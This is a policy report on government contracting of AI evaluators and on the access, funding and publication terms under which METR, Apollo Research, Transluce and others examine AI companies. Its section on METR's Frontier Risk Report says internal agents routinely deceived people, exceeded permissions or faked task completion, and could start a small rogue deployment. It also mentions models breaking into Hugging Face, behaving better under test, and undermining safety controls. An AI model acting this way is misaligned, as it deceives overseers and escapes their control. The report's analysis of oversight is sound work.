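The UK institute has bought much of its outside work from Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research group. In February 2024 it paid the group £155,012 for sets of test tasks without inviting other bids. DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024) states that, for technical reasons, nobody else could supply them. In December 2024 Rethink Priorities won another £545,000 to build "capture the flag" exercises, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden item to find (DSIT, 2025). A £5 million contract followed in July 2025 for research and evaluations on hacking and on models' ability to act by themselves. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists 18 bids for it. The contracts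 differ in scope, but the number of bids suggests that the government had far more suppliers to choose from than 17 months earlier. Rethink Priorities also acts as the legal home of younger research projects, so the notices don't necessarily show which team did the work.

In October 2024 the institute even hired an outside company, Smarter Society, to run the fund it used to buy evaluations, because it wanted to "massively increase" the number it had. The contract was worth £2.3 million, though the notice from DSIT (2025) does not separate the company's fee from any money for evaluations. DSIT's notices for this contract and for the hacking puzzles are both dated October 2025, after the contracts had ended, so it would have been difficult for anyone to question the arrangements in time.

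#### The European Union

The EU AI Office went further and hired outsiders to help enforce the AI Act. Its *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* tender notice ties the work to the articles that give the office its enforcement powers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, the tender was worth €9.08 million and had six parts. Five parts each covered one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and broader risks to society.

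FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that tests models and their safeguards, leads the group that won the weapons contract. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), names SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, with three subcontractors, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Over three years they will hold workshops, build tests, attack models' safeguards, brief the Commission on new dangers and propose thresholds to guide later evaluations. Proposing thresholds is probably the most important of these tasks, because a threshold helps to determine which results count as alarming. The Commission keeps the power to act against a company, but private organisations will supply much of the reasoning behind its decisions.

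METR also has a paid contract to advise the EU AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. The office gave the work on risks to society to Technopolis Group, a consultancy whose partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis had earlier helped the office prepare the Code of Practice, so it knows the rules well but may be slow to notice weaknesses in a process it helped run.

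#### The United States

In August 2025 the Commerce Department signed agreements with five organisations to develop tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. The five include Battelle, a large nonprofit that manages laboratories; the consultancy Deloitte; and SecureBio. The agreements set terms for future orders but don't guarantee any. The department's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* notice sets a ceiling of $3 million and allows orders for up to five years. SecureBio's agreement had produced about $332,000 in orders, roughly a ninth of the ceiling, when Federal Compass recorded it on its *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA* page.

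| Government | Supplier | Work | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2024 | Rethink Priorities (nonprofit) | Sets of test tasks | £155,012 |
| UK, October 2024 | Smarter Society (company) | Running a fund for outside evaluations | £2.3 million |
| UK, December 2024 | Rethink Priorities (nonprofit) | Hacking puzzles | £545,000 |
| UK, July 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | Hacking and autonomy | £5 million |
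| US, August 2025 | Battelle, Deloitte, SecureBio and two others | Chemical and biological tests | Up to $3 million |
| EU, early 2026 | Group led by FAR.AI (nonprofit) | Weapons risks | Part of €9.08 million |
| EU, early 2026 | Group led by Technopolis (company) | Risks to society | Part of €9.08 million |

Several of the best-known organisations that test AI models for governments sell their services for profit, though people often call them all "institutes" or "labs", which obscures this. According to Scale AI's *first independent model evaluator for the USAISI*, the company became the US institute's first outside evaluator and planned to let developers test a model once and share the results with several government institutes. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests models for both governments and the companies that build them. Such firms may have to criticise the work of companies they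 want to sell to, though they aren't necessarily less careful than charities.

### Advice, meetings and staff

Much of what nonprofits do for governments is unpaid. METR's *Updates* page lists responses to five federal consultations between June 2023 and March 2025, including a NIST draft on generative AI and a Commerce Department proposal to require developers to report on their most advanced models. It also lists written testimony to the US Senate from METR's president, Chris Painter, dated 30 September 2026, on how OpenAI's models came to break into Hugging Face. This advice comes from people who have tested advanced models, but officials don't have to follow it, and METR does not say how often they have.

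METR is also a member of the NIST consortium and a partner of the UK institute, which METR lists as a funder. The institute has asked METR to independently review the failed cyber test of July 2026. When METR assesses a company, its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. Its report for the institute may well be severe, but readers should still know about the funding.

RAND's most visible recent work has been to bring industry, government and civil society together. Gil Gekker of Irregular and Rachel Steratore of RAND led a project that interviewed people from all three about how to protect AI systems from theft and sabotage, then held a workshop to rank the priorities. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of more than 20 leaders and experts. Participants thought the most important step was a national strategy to deter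 foreign states from stealing AI models, and that a shared library of security advice offered the best value for money. The recommendations also included technical standards, auditing methods and systems for sharing information about incidents.

A meeting like this can help a government find out what rival companies agree on, and RAND has worked with officials for decades. But Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, and the company sells some of the services that the paper recommends. Specifications for expert attacks on AI systems, which are part of Irregular's business, ranked second for value for money. RAND disclosed all this prominently, gave independent reviewers the full disclosure before they began, and asked them to look for bias. That is better practice than in most reports in this field, but it would have been better still to leave the design to people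 with no commercial interest in the recommendations.

Some institutes supply people for official bodies. In June 2026 a researcher from the Center for AI Safety joined the EU's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 experts who advise the EU AI Office and national authorities on topics such as assessing risks and classifying models, according to CAIS (2026). The British government also paid an organisation £720,000 to find and hire the experts who would write the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science for governments, according to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025).

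### Grants from the UK institute

Under a contract, the government decides what it wants and pays somebody to deliver it, whereas under a grant, researchers propose projects and the government chooses which to fund. The UK institute has run three grant programmes, and their recipients include universities as well as nonprofits.

The earliest programme, for "systemic" safety, supported 20 projects on how to protect services such as hospitals and power grids as they start to use AI. It offered £200,000 for a year's work, with two public research funders as partners, according to C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*. A Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, worth £5 million in total according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world. AISI's *Grants* page says the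 institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. This protects public money, but a small charity has to cover each month's salaries before it is paid.

The largest programme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The institute launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and new partners had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI promised £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other backers are an unusual mixture:

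- **Companies:** Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft
- **Public bodies:** the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and two British research agencies
- **Philanthropists and investors:** among them Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose the projects from more than 800 applications across 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, which is building an AI system with one part that proposes explanations and another that checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT received a grant to study how rules and incentives could keep AI agents under control. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the programme could also offer computing power and advice from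 the institute's researchers.

Although companies contributed money, the institute selected the research, using outside expert reviewers and a separate board to moderate their judgements. Nothing it has published suggests that a company could veto a project. Alignment research is also less awkward for a company to fund than an evaluation of its own model, since the results may improve its products. But a programme that depends on voluntary contributions is hard to plan. In February the institute promised to open another round in the summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* page said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, without giving a reason.

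### Federally funded research centres

American agencies, especially in defence, have long used a more formal kind of outside help, the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). A university, nonprofit or company runs the center for a sponsoring agency. The agency creates one when it has a long-term need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute are both FFRDCs. MITRE runs several, and RAND runs some alongside its donor-funded research.

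In return for steady work, the centre generally can't compete with companies for other government contracts, and it needs its sponsor's permission to work for anyone else. These restrictions let the sponsor trust it with secret information, and with companies' confidential data, that an ordinary contractor would not see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes the centres as outside assessors of frontier models because the restrictions keep them from relying on money from AI developers, and because those working for the Defense Department already have secure buildings and technical staff.

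A charity funded by donations chooses its own questions and can criticise any government without asking permission. It can also help several governments at once, as METR and SecureBio both do. METR refuses money from AI companies, but this is its own policy, which no agency enforces. A charity's staff usually can't see classified material unless an agency arranges clearance for them. This has become a bigger handicap since June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 made the government's main test of hacking ability secret.

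Nonprofits also differ from defence laboratories in security. A defence laboratory has guards, separate networks and decades of practice at keeping out spies, and few charities could afford similar protection. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to reach publicly available models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

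An FFRDC is therefore well protected from AI companies but depends heavily on its sponsor. If the White House told an agency to stop publishing, the agency's FFRDC would probably have to stop too. METR could continue to publish, within the limits of its agreements with the companies it examined.

### What governments gain and what it costs them

The most obvious gain is speed. The Taskforce, the best example, found 11 partners within about four months of Hogarth's arrival, while hiring the same range of specialists might have taken years. Formal contracts are slower. The EU AI Office issued its tender in 2025, and the winners began work in early 2026, only about half a year before the office could enforce the law.

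Nonprofits can also pay more than a civil service pay scale allows, though usually less than an AI company. It makes little sense for every government to employ its own virologists to write test questions for AI when SecureBio can spread the cost over several clients. But a mistake in SecureBio's test could mislead the US government and the EU at the same time.

However, governments can overcome the obstacles of pay and skills. The UK institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It bought more outside evaluations as its own team grew, so buying help has not stopped it from building its own expertise.

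The risk is greater when a government has little expertise of its own, because it may be unable to tell whether the work it buys is good. DSIT gave quality 70% of the marks when it compared bids for its £5 million contract, but that only helps if somebody in the department can judge quality. Britain now has people who can, while the EU AI Office has only a few dozen. They may have to defend a contractor's test in court against a company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros, and they will need to understand the test almost as well as the people who wrote it.

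The American institute looks the most vulnerable because its budget has not grown since 2024 and it has no permanent leader. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times the institute's yearly budget. If that gap persists, the best public knowledge in the United States of how to test frontier models may be held by a private charity that voters and Congress do not control.

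Most nonprofits are much smaller than METR. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists 17 people on its research team, up from 11, and GovAI is one of the better-known institutes. At that size, two resignations can delay a project for months. Small groups may also need donations to finish work that a government wants. Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI $500,000 to develop tests of manipulation for the EU AI Office's contractors, and gave Apart Research, another nonprofit, $200,000 for related work before the August enforcement date. Founders Pledge argues that the American, British and European bodies all need outside expertise "simply to fulfil their basic mandates". It has an interest in saying this because it raises money for such groups, but its grants support the point in Europe's case. The Commission is getting work that its contract did not fully pay for, and it has no guarantee that donors will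 pay again.

A government can also lose knowledge when a contractor leaves. The EU's agreements run for about three years, and officials who spend that time managing suppliers may learn more about procurement than about AI models. A government can reduce this risk by putting its own researchers on the contractor's team and insisting on the right to keep and change the tests. The UK institute has done something similar with its grants. Its staff help shape projects and can advise researchers throughout.

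## On what terms do independent evaluators examine AI companies?

Several of the nonprofits that write tests for governments also examine AI companies directly, under agreements they negotiate with each company separately. The value of their findings depends heavily on those agreements, so readers need to know what the evaluators saw, how long they had, who chose the questions, who paid, and who could cut or delay the report.

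Like government testers, private evaluators run short of time. In April 2025 METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than it had for earlier models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

The choice of questions is less visible. OpenAI has described its outside testing as open-ended, with each team applying its own methods to early versions of a model. But the company coordinated the set of subjects, which for GPT-5 included long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Even careful evaluators can miss a danger that nobody asked them to examine.

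Until recently, outsiders also usually saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. Some of the worst harms could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's own controls as much as on the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo points out that the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

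### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally, rather than testing one model before release. METR wanted to know whether those agents could deliberately cause harm inside the companies, and whether anyone would stop them.

In February and March, the companies let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' written reasoning, and see confidential information about how staff used the models. The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on negotiating the agreements (Neal & Leroy, 2026), which suggests that the terms needed a good deal of bargaining.

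METR organised its evidence around means, motive and opportunity. It tested what the agents could do with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to work out how to mimic sunlight. It judged what the agents might try by collecting incidents from public documents, the companies' private reports and its own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour.

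The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or went beyond what they had permission to do, in order to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

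METR drew three main conclusions:

- The agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.
- They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.
- Sturdier rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

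METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's account in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence went into the public version, but they had no editorial control over that version. A company could therefore keep unfavorable evidence from the public without being able to change METR's conclusion. This is a reasonable compromise, but readers cannot check the conclusion where the supporting evidence is missing.

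The findings are also limited to four companies in early 2026, and METR expected the situation to change quickly. The reassuring conclusion assumes that a company notices something and investigates. A rogue deployment might last much longer at a company with little interest in looking.

METR also published a survey of 349 technical staff in the same period. It was for research on how far AI is automating software work, so it is not part of the evidence for these conclusions.

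METR considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than tests of one model at its release. The list of evaluations in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* reflects this view, with nine reports on individual models from 2025 but only two from the first nine months of 2026.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Later that month Anthropic and other companies promised to hire outside auditors under the White House accord.

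Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team this access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, because some would help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets outsiders see the information and publish their reasoning about the risks.

Six METR employees work on company computers in Anthropic's offices and can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

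Anthropic describes the redactions as narrow, and they are compared with a veto, but they can still remove the most important evidence. The clearest example so far is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

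In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions in METR's report. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British office, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White refused to give the committee the full report because the redacted information could help other developers move faster, but concedes that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

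Parliament therefore has METR's conclusion without the evidence behind it. White's reason for the cuts is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could worsen the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. But Anthropic also has commercial secrets to protect, and the committee can't tell which concern led to each cut.

METR's access still let it give the public a correction that an evaluator limited to Anthropic's public statement could not have made. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, although it thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up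 of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman made a similar promise of employee-level access on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

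Transluce, a research laboratory that studies how models behave, has published its terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff will work at OpenAI and examine the tests the company uses to detect faults such as deception and manipulation in its models. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model. They can also read the models' unedited reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts from past runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe.

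OpenAI must approve each member of the assessment team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the team's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second exception is probably more serious, since Apollo's main argument for putting evaluators inside companies is that a model can do harm before its release. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside OpenAI's management but still within the wider organisation. Transluce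 can also take disputes to that committee.

Apollo Research has more time, and six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors. They will study whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of this work as an essential part of the agreement.

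NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI did this voluntarily. Both judgements seem right, since OpenAI has let in capable people with useful questions but kept much more control than Anthropic has over METR. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

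The main terms compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Legal form and payment | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | Nonprofit, unpaid | Top internal models, their reasoning and confidential information | Companies approve which non-public facts appear |
| METR at Anthropic | Nonprofit, unpaid | Employee-like, for six people | No veto, but narrow redactions |
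| Accenture at Anthropic | Consulting firm, paid by Anthropic | Less than METR has | More limited right to publish than METR has |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Nonprofit, unpaid | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected records | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Research organisation that normally charges | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Redactions and possible delay |
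| METR at OpenAI | Nonprofit, unpaid | Agreed scope | Redactions and possible delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Company | Agreed scope | Redactions and possible delay |

These evaluators have different legal forms and incentives, though news reports often group them together as independent researchers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, Inc.) and Transluce are nonprofits. Goodfire is a business that studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo Research operates more like a professional services firm and also offers a monitoring product called Watcher.

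### Who pays the evaluator?

METR discloses any conflict of interest it can't remove and takes no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments. It also can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, which would be an obvious way around the compensation rule.

Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price for its evaluations, because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry like those that audit other businesses. To protect its judgement, it refuses any payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome. It also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from work on that company.

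A fee might even make a relationship cleaner than a favour would, since both sides know what the company is buying, and the value of a favour is harder to judge. But a paid evaluator usually wants to be hired again, and a rule against tying payment to results doesn't remove that incentive. METR's rule gives stronger protection, but few organisations could follow it because few have donors who will cover the full cost of the work.

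Anthropic itself seems uneasy about paying its own evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company hired Accenture to place evaluators inside it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large for its survival to depend much on one contract, but the partners responsible for this one may still want to keep the client.

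### What the evaluators still need from the company

METR refuses money from AI companies but still relies on them for what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. It uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The arrangement is sensible, but it is still a benefit in kind. OpenAI will likewise cover Transluce's computing costs and provide its devices and temporary workspace.

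METR could probably buy much of this itself with pledged donations, since anyone can pay to use a released model, but it can't buy access to unreleased models or internal documents.

METR lists 15 reports on individual models or pairs of models since 2023, and companies cooperated on 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models with published weights, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. METR says it occasionally tests other released models without the developer's involvement, but for a closed model such tests reveal nothing about the company's internal use or its safeguards.

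*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. This is a fair objection to Amodei's comparison with banking. A bank that ejects its supervisors has to deal with the state, whereas a company that ejects METR would face only bad publicity, unless a contract said otherwise. Government institutes also depend mostly on voluntary agreements, but they can at least warn other officials who have legal powers.

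An evaluator that expects to return might also soften its findings, perhaps without noticing. METR's published work provides some evidence against this. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported the section of its risk report on the danger of AI automating research. It also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had read the complete version of Anthropic's report on whether one of its models might commit sabotage, and commented on what the company cut from the public version.

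Anthropic still invited METR into its offices that autumn, so public criticism did not end the relationship. However, a finding that Anthropic should delay a valuable product would hurt the company far more than criticism of an argument in a report. As far as outsiders can tell, no evaluator has yet had to publish such a finding over a company's strong opposition.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Under the confidentiality rules that METR (2026) describes, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR needs these rules for companies to trust it, but they leave few colleagues able to challenge a doubtful judgement before it reaches the public.

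Evaluators mainly respond to restrictions on their work by disclosing them. Apollo Research calls its right to describe restrictions "meta-transparency". Transluce will follow AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for recording an evaluator's working conditions. These measures should discourage unreasonable refusals, because companies know the public will hear about them. They help less when an evaluator never asks a question, either because nobody outside the company knows enough to ask it or because asking would be awkward.

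In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Auditors check claims against settled methods, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that many researchers can debate it and develop better methods. However careful METR's October assessment was, it falls well short of this standard because it was heavily redacted.

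Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) asks developers to make specific safety claims that evaluators can try to verify or disprove, and to report the results publicly. It also warns that evaluation "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence over decisions. A clear claim would make it harder for a company to change what counts as success after a bad result. But somebody has to choose the claims, and a company will prefer the ones it expects to pass.

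### Too few evaluators

Even under perfect terms, there would be too few people to do the work. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, and the six people at Anthropic equal almost a quarter of that number. METR has also agreed to assess OpenAI, review the failed British cyber test, investigate Anthropic's own incidents and advise the EU AI Office. All this work requires people who understand advanced models and whom a company will trust with its secrets.

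METR has money to hire, but suitable candidates are scarce, and the AI companies want the same people. Hiring inexperienced staff would not help, because access is only useful to someone who knows what to look for. Discussing the Anthropic arrangement, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

The companies have thousands of employees and can run AI agents around the clock. Six outsiders can't follow everything such a company does, even with an employee's access, so they have to pick a few questions and rely on staff to tell them where to look. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face, which should help with subjects that METR does not cover. But METR is currently too small to supply every major developer with a team like the one at Anthropic.

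## Where do the institutes divide the work, and where do they repeat it?

With so few qualified evaluators, it matters whether they work on different problems or on the same ones. Nobody is in charge of dividing the work. Governments founded their institutes separately, companies negotiated their own agreements, and nonprofits mostly chose their own subjects. In early December 2026, the main organisations covered six tasks roughly like this:

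| Task | Who does it | Main overlap | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | UK institute and its grant holders, universities, nonprofits, AI companies | Research on keeping AI under human control | Outsiders rarely learn how companies train their models |
| Test building | UK institute, SecureBio, METR, Rethink Priorities, FAR.AI, Scale | Chemical and biological tests | Tests of manipulation depend partly on donations |
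| Pre-release testing | US and UK institutes, US security agencies, METR, Apollo Research | Hacking | Chinese models, and models that companies use only internally |
| Checking company practices | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Accenture, EU AI Office | Several teams at Anthropic and at OpenAI | Most other developers |
| Writing standards | NIST, ISO/IEC, CEN and CENELEC, the EU Code's chairs, Frontier Model Forum | Guidance on how to run tests | Agreement on how much danger is too much |
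| Enforcement | EU AI Office, California, New York from January 2027 | Reports of incidents | No US federal or British law on frontier models in general |

The work overlaps most in tests of hacking and weapons knowledge. *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* (Desmarais, 2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the US institute's subjects. The UK institute also tests for hacking and biological weapons, American security agencies have their own hacking benchmark, and the EU has hired contractors to work on the same risks. This overlap is partly sensible because governments fear these dangers most.

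Microsoft signed testing agreements with the American and British institutes on the same day in May. It called the agreements similar, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The company also said it would build shared datasets and workflows with American government scientists to test its models. If British testers later used the same datasets, their tests would share any gaps in the data.

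Much less of the public work concerns whether a hostile state could steal a model. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's former chief scientist, told *The Guardian* in October that AI companies don't have the security to prevent this (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). RAND's five security levels can be used to measure the problem, but the plans Transluce and Apollo Research have published for their work at OpenAI are about how models behave, not how well the company guards them.

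The fewest people work on enforcement. The EU AI Office is the only body in the table that can both test a frontier model and seek a fine for its developer. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was planning to tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. Butcher describes these rules as duties for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power or water, so they would not apply to companies just because they develop AI.

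### The international network

The most deliberate attempt to share the work is a network of government institutes. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form it, and it first met in San Francisco that November. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had backed the plan in Seoul but were not founding members.

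Some members joined before they had an institute. Australia announced its own only in November 2025, and Kenya had given no details of one when it joined. The published figures, some of them early plans, suggest that most members are small:

| Member | Institute began | Reported resources |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
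| Japan | February 2024 | About 23 staff |
| Singapore | May 2024, from an existing research centre | S$10 million a year |
| South Korea | November 2024 | At least 30 staff and 10–20 billion won a year |
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | About eight times the American budget |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million a year |

#### From safety to measurement

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK institute its coordinator. The new name describes a scientific project rather than a group of safety institutes. The United States had dropped "safety" from its institute's name six months earlier, and had cancelled plans to send the institute's staff to the Paris summit in February 2025. The narrower purpose probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay involved.

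In 2024, Belfield proposed that the national institutes run most evaluations of frontier models and coordinate them through summits every six to twelve months. The network could then grow into an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, which would develop common safeguards and monitor whether countries were following them. This would have divided the work between national bodies, which would examine the models, and an international body, which would examine the national systems. No such agency exists. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has promised to use the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue common safety standards, but this diplomatic goal does not include a plan for who tests what.

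#### The joint tests

The network's members have run joint exercises to find out whether institutes in different countries can test the same model in the same way. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, so no institute needed special access. The tests covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts not in a document it had been given.

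Singapore led a larger exercise in February 2025. The participants tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model both judged the answers. The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the AI judge did not always agree with the humans. An institute that tested only in English with an automated judge could have missed both problems.

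In July 2025 the members moved on to testing AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on hacking. The participants ran open and closed models on public benchmarks, mainly to learn how to run such tests, since small choices in the setup can change an agent's score. They were not trying to rank the models or decide whether any of them was safe.

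Through this work, the institutes have loosely specialised, with Singapore leading on languages and everyday misuse and the UK on hacking. This makes good use of local knowledge, since British testers are unlikely to notice a bad translation into Telugu. But it has not much reduced the work of the two largest institutes. As far as the public record shows, only the British and American institutes regularly test leading closed models before release, and both test them for hacking.

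Companies have had their own reasons to resist a wider role for the network. In April 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. At the time, the UK institute was struggling to get access to several companies' unreleased models. Clegg had an obvious interest in fewer tests, but his concern was reasonable, because ten institutes that each wanted several weeks with a model could delay its release for most of a year if they tested it one after another.

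### Two testers in one government

Duplication is also a problem within the United States. The country's institute was already testing unreleased models, with help from other agencies, when the White House began preparing something similar.

On 5 May, the day the Commerce Department announced its new agreements, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber office was working on a separate framework that would have required the Pentagon to test models for safety before federal, state and local governments used them. Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* reported that the same office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, on a planned order that would authorize intelligence and other agencies to review advanced models.

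Executive Order 14409, which followed in June, gave security agencies the lead on hacking tests. Gizmodo reports that some officials saw this as handing the institute's existing work to a new group. The White House replied that many agencies contribute to its AI agenda, a reply that doesn't deny that they are doing the same work.

The officials' complaint had merit for hacking. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) describes the resulting framework as a test of whether models can find software flaws or support sophisticated cyberattacks, which the institute was already studying. The complaint is weaker for chemical and biological weapons, which the order's benchmark leaves out.

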